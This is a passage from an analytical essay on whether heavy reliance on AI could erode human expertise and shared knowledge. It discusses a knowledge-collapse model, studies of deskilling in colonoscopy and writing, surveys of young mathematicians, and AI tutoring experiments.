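Fernando Borretti expects companies that keep people involved to lose to companies that don't, and Loh's experts and Sahai's research groups would both take time and money. A government could put the same burden on every company it regulates, but foreign companies might then overtake them.

Adding a person can also make a decision worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. Combinations did worse mainly on decision-making tasks,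 and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Sahai himself links to this study and agrees that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. If the pattern still holds, it is now worse for experts, because AI systems are the better partner on many more tasks. Later results are mixed. People in the experiment on over-reliance and under-reliance would have done better by accepting all the AI system's advice, but the researchers who used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than those who mostly left the work to it.

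Most such experiments measure what happens when a person makes the final decision on each case. Experts who test the system instead don't lower its accuracy by overruling correct answers, and a few of them can test it for many hospitals. Society may therefore need fewer experts with more responsibility, but they would still have to learn their field somewhere.

### How good answers could use up shared knowledge

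AI may weaken people's motive to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which very good AI advice gradually destroys the shared knowledge people need to use it. The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows how a collapse could happen but gives no evidence that one has begun.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared by a whole community, like what doctors collectively know about diseases. Specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who struggles with a difficult case learns about her patient and also learns a little about medicine, which she can pass on to other doctors. She makes the effort mainly to help her patient. If an AI system tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to make that effort, and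 other doctors miss out on what she would have learned about medicine.

General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. If $X_t$ is the stock of general knowledge in period $t$, and $L_t$ is what people's efforts add to it, the next period's stock is given by

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + L_t} + \Sigma^2,$$

where $\Sigma^2$ measures how quickly the world changes. Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 1 and the stock is 1/2. People then have to add 1/2 in every period just to keep it there. If they stop learning altogether, the stock falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, and so on towards zero.

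If people add only half as much as before, the stock settles at about 0.39. But in the model, their contributions would then fall further. A doctor who knows less medicine gets less out of examining a patient closely, so she makes less effort, and the next generation of doctors inherits even less general knowledge.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge declines as AI improves but settles above zero. If effort falls by more than 4%, communities that start with general knowledge below a tipping point eventually lose it all, while the rest keep a healthy stock. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community eventually loses its general knowledge.

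Even without a tipping point, very accurate AI eventually makes people worse off in the model, although moderately accurate AI can help them. So Cowen could be right that AI will bring enormous gains to economics, but those gains could still disappear later.

### What would have to be true for a collapse?

The model depends on several strong assumptions. Specific knowledge is worthless to someone without general knowledge. AI supplies specific knowledge but adds nothing to the general stock. People can't learn about their own case without also learning something general, and they ignore the benefit to others when they decide how hard to work. (Acemoglu and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in extensions of the model.)

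In the basic model, the AI system's advice stays as accurate as ever and becomes useless only because nobody knows enough to apply it. The collapse therefore depends on rejecting premise 4, that a correct answer is all people need, as well as premise 5. A patient can swallow the right pill without knowing any pharmacology, so the first assumption is more plausible for doctors, who have to fit advice to a patient, than for patients.

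*Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and some people would study medicine even if it brought them no advantage. If such enthusiasts kept adding a tenth of what everyone used to add, or 0.05 per period, then under the formula above the stock would settle at 0.2, less than half its original level, instead of falling to zero.

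Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, although the outcome depends on it. They also think people might spend the time they save on harder problems that add more to shared knowledge. A doctor who no longer has to work out routine diagnoses could study rare diseases. If enough people did this, the mechanism would fail.

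The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi describe a study which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Unlike answers on Stack Overflow, which anyone can read, answers in a private chat are seen only by the person who asked. However, programmers may have moved the same discussions to internal company pages and other places where researchers can't count them, and many of the missing questions may have been ones that the site had already answered.

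Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, because each person's effort then benefits more people. But this remedy has limits, since in very large communities each tenfold increase in size raises the AI accuracy they can withstand by only a fixed amount. Professional training requirements also help, since doctors who must complete years of study can't skip that study because AI is good.

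The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) also describes a more drastic policy, in which a government would suspend personalised AI advice until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit how accurate the advice could be. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. A hospital would have to tell patients that a better diagnosis existed and that the law prevented doctors from seeing it. A rule that trainees must make their own diagnosis before they see the AI system's would be easier to defend.

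### Are experts already losing their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that had started using AI to highlight suspicious growths. The study covered only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients.

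Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain the difference. Three months is also too short to show whether skills keep declining. If AI reliably finds the growths, patients may be better off overall even if the doctors have become worse at finding them without it. The loss of skill matters most when the system is unavailable, or when the doctors are supposed to notice what it misses.

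Weaker evidence comes from a small laboratory study in which people wrote essays with a language model. When they later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi warn that nobody knows whether the effect lasts or occurs outside the laboratory.

Beginners may also never acquire the skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models workplaces where novices learn by working alongside experts, because the skills are hard to write down. In the model, automating entry-level tasks increases output immediately, but it can slow later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts, even if just as many novices have jobs. Ide also finds that technology can speed up growth if it lets more novices learn from the best experts.

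### Mathematicians who may not stay

Many young mathematicians already doubt that they have a future in the field. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers.

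People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, and those who expect to leave may not leave. A mathematician who leaves a university to test AI systems at a company is still an expert. But if many mathematicians give up mathematics altogether, universities can't replace them quickly. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably not be an independent researcher until well into the 2030s, so a shortage would appear late and take years to fix.

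Young mathematicians also need problems to work on. Terence Tao has warned that people are using AI to mine good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that they could become scarce. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. The original project then never reaches its full potential. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

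The supply of mathematical problems does renew itself to some extent, because a solution often suggests new questions. But people have to understand the solution well enough to see those questions, or ask an AI system to find them. A student can learn from a problem that AI has solved, just as she learns from textbook exercises, but she can't easily build a career on it while universities reward people for being first.

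Secrecy may do more damage than scarcity. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pooling knowledge is the best protection against collapse, and mathematicians who hide their best ideas pool less of what they know. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that universities give up what they call an "ownership culture", in which credit depends on publishing first, and judge young mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations. A student who lost a race to an AI system would then lose less and have less reason to hide her ideas. This might work in a small department, but a committee with 500 applicants would find it much harder to discuss mathematics with each of them than to count papers.

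### Could AI train experts, or keep knowledge growing without them?

Defenders of premise 5 can reply that AI will also be the best teacher anyone has had. In an experiment in Turkey in 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

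These chatbots used GPT-4, and today's systems could be much better tutors, but the experiment still suggests that it matters whether an AI system teaches or just answers. It also matters in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile and specific answers make it less so. In that model, an AI system that taught a doctor more medicine would help prevent a collapse, while one that simply diagnosed her patients would make a collapse more likely. But even a student with an excellent tutor has no reason to spend ten years learning a subject unless she believes that somebody will want what she has learned.

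The reply is stronger if AI itself can add to general knowledge. In the numerical example, people had to add 1/2 in each period to keep the stock at 1/2. If AI added that much, the stock would stay there even if nobody learned anything. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, such as formal proofs. They find that better specific answers from AI still reduce general knowledge when AI also contributes some of its own. But they hold that contribution fixed while improving the answers, whereas a better AI system would probably give better answers and contribute more.

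So premise 5 could become true, and it is closest to being true in mathematics. If every mathematician retired tomorrow, AI systems could keep producing correct theorems and proof assistants could keep checking them. But for people to use those theorems, the systems would also have to find good concepts, explain them and publish them, and a company might choose not to publish.

Premise 5 would fail much sooner in medicine. When a new disease appears, somebody has to notice that several patients have something unusual, take samples, work out how the disease spreads and run trials of possible treatments. AI could help with all of this, and may one day do most of it with robots. At present, much of the evidence that keeps AI's medical answers up to date comes from doctors and scientists. Hospitals that stopped training doctors would need many years to replace them.
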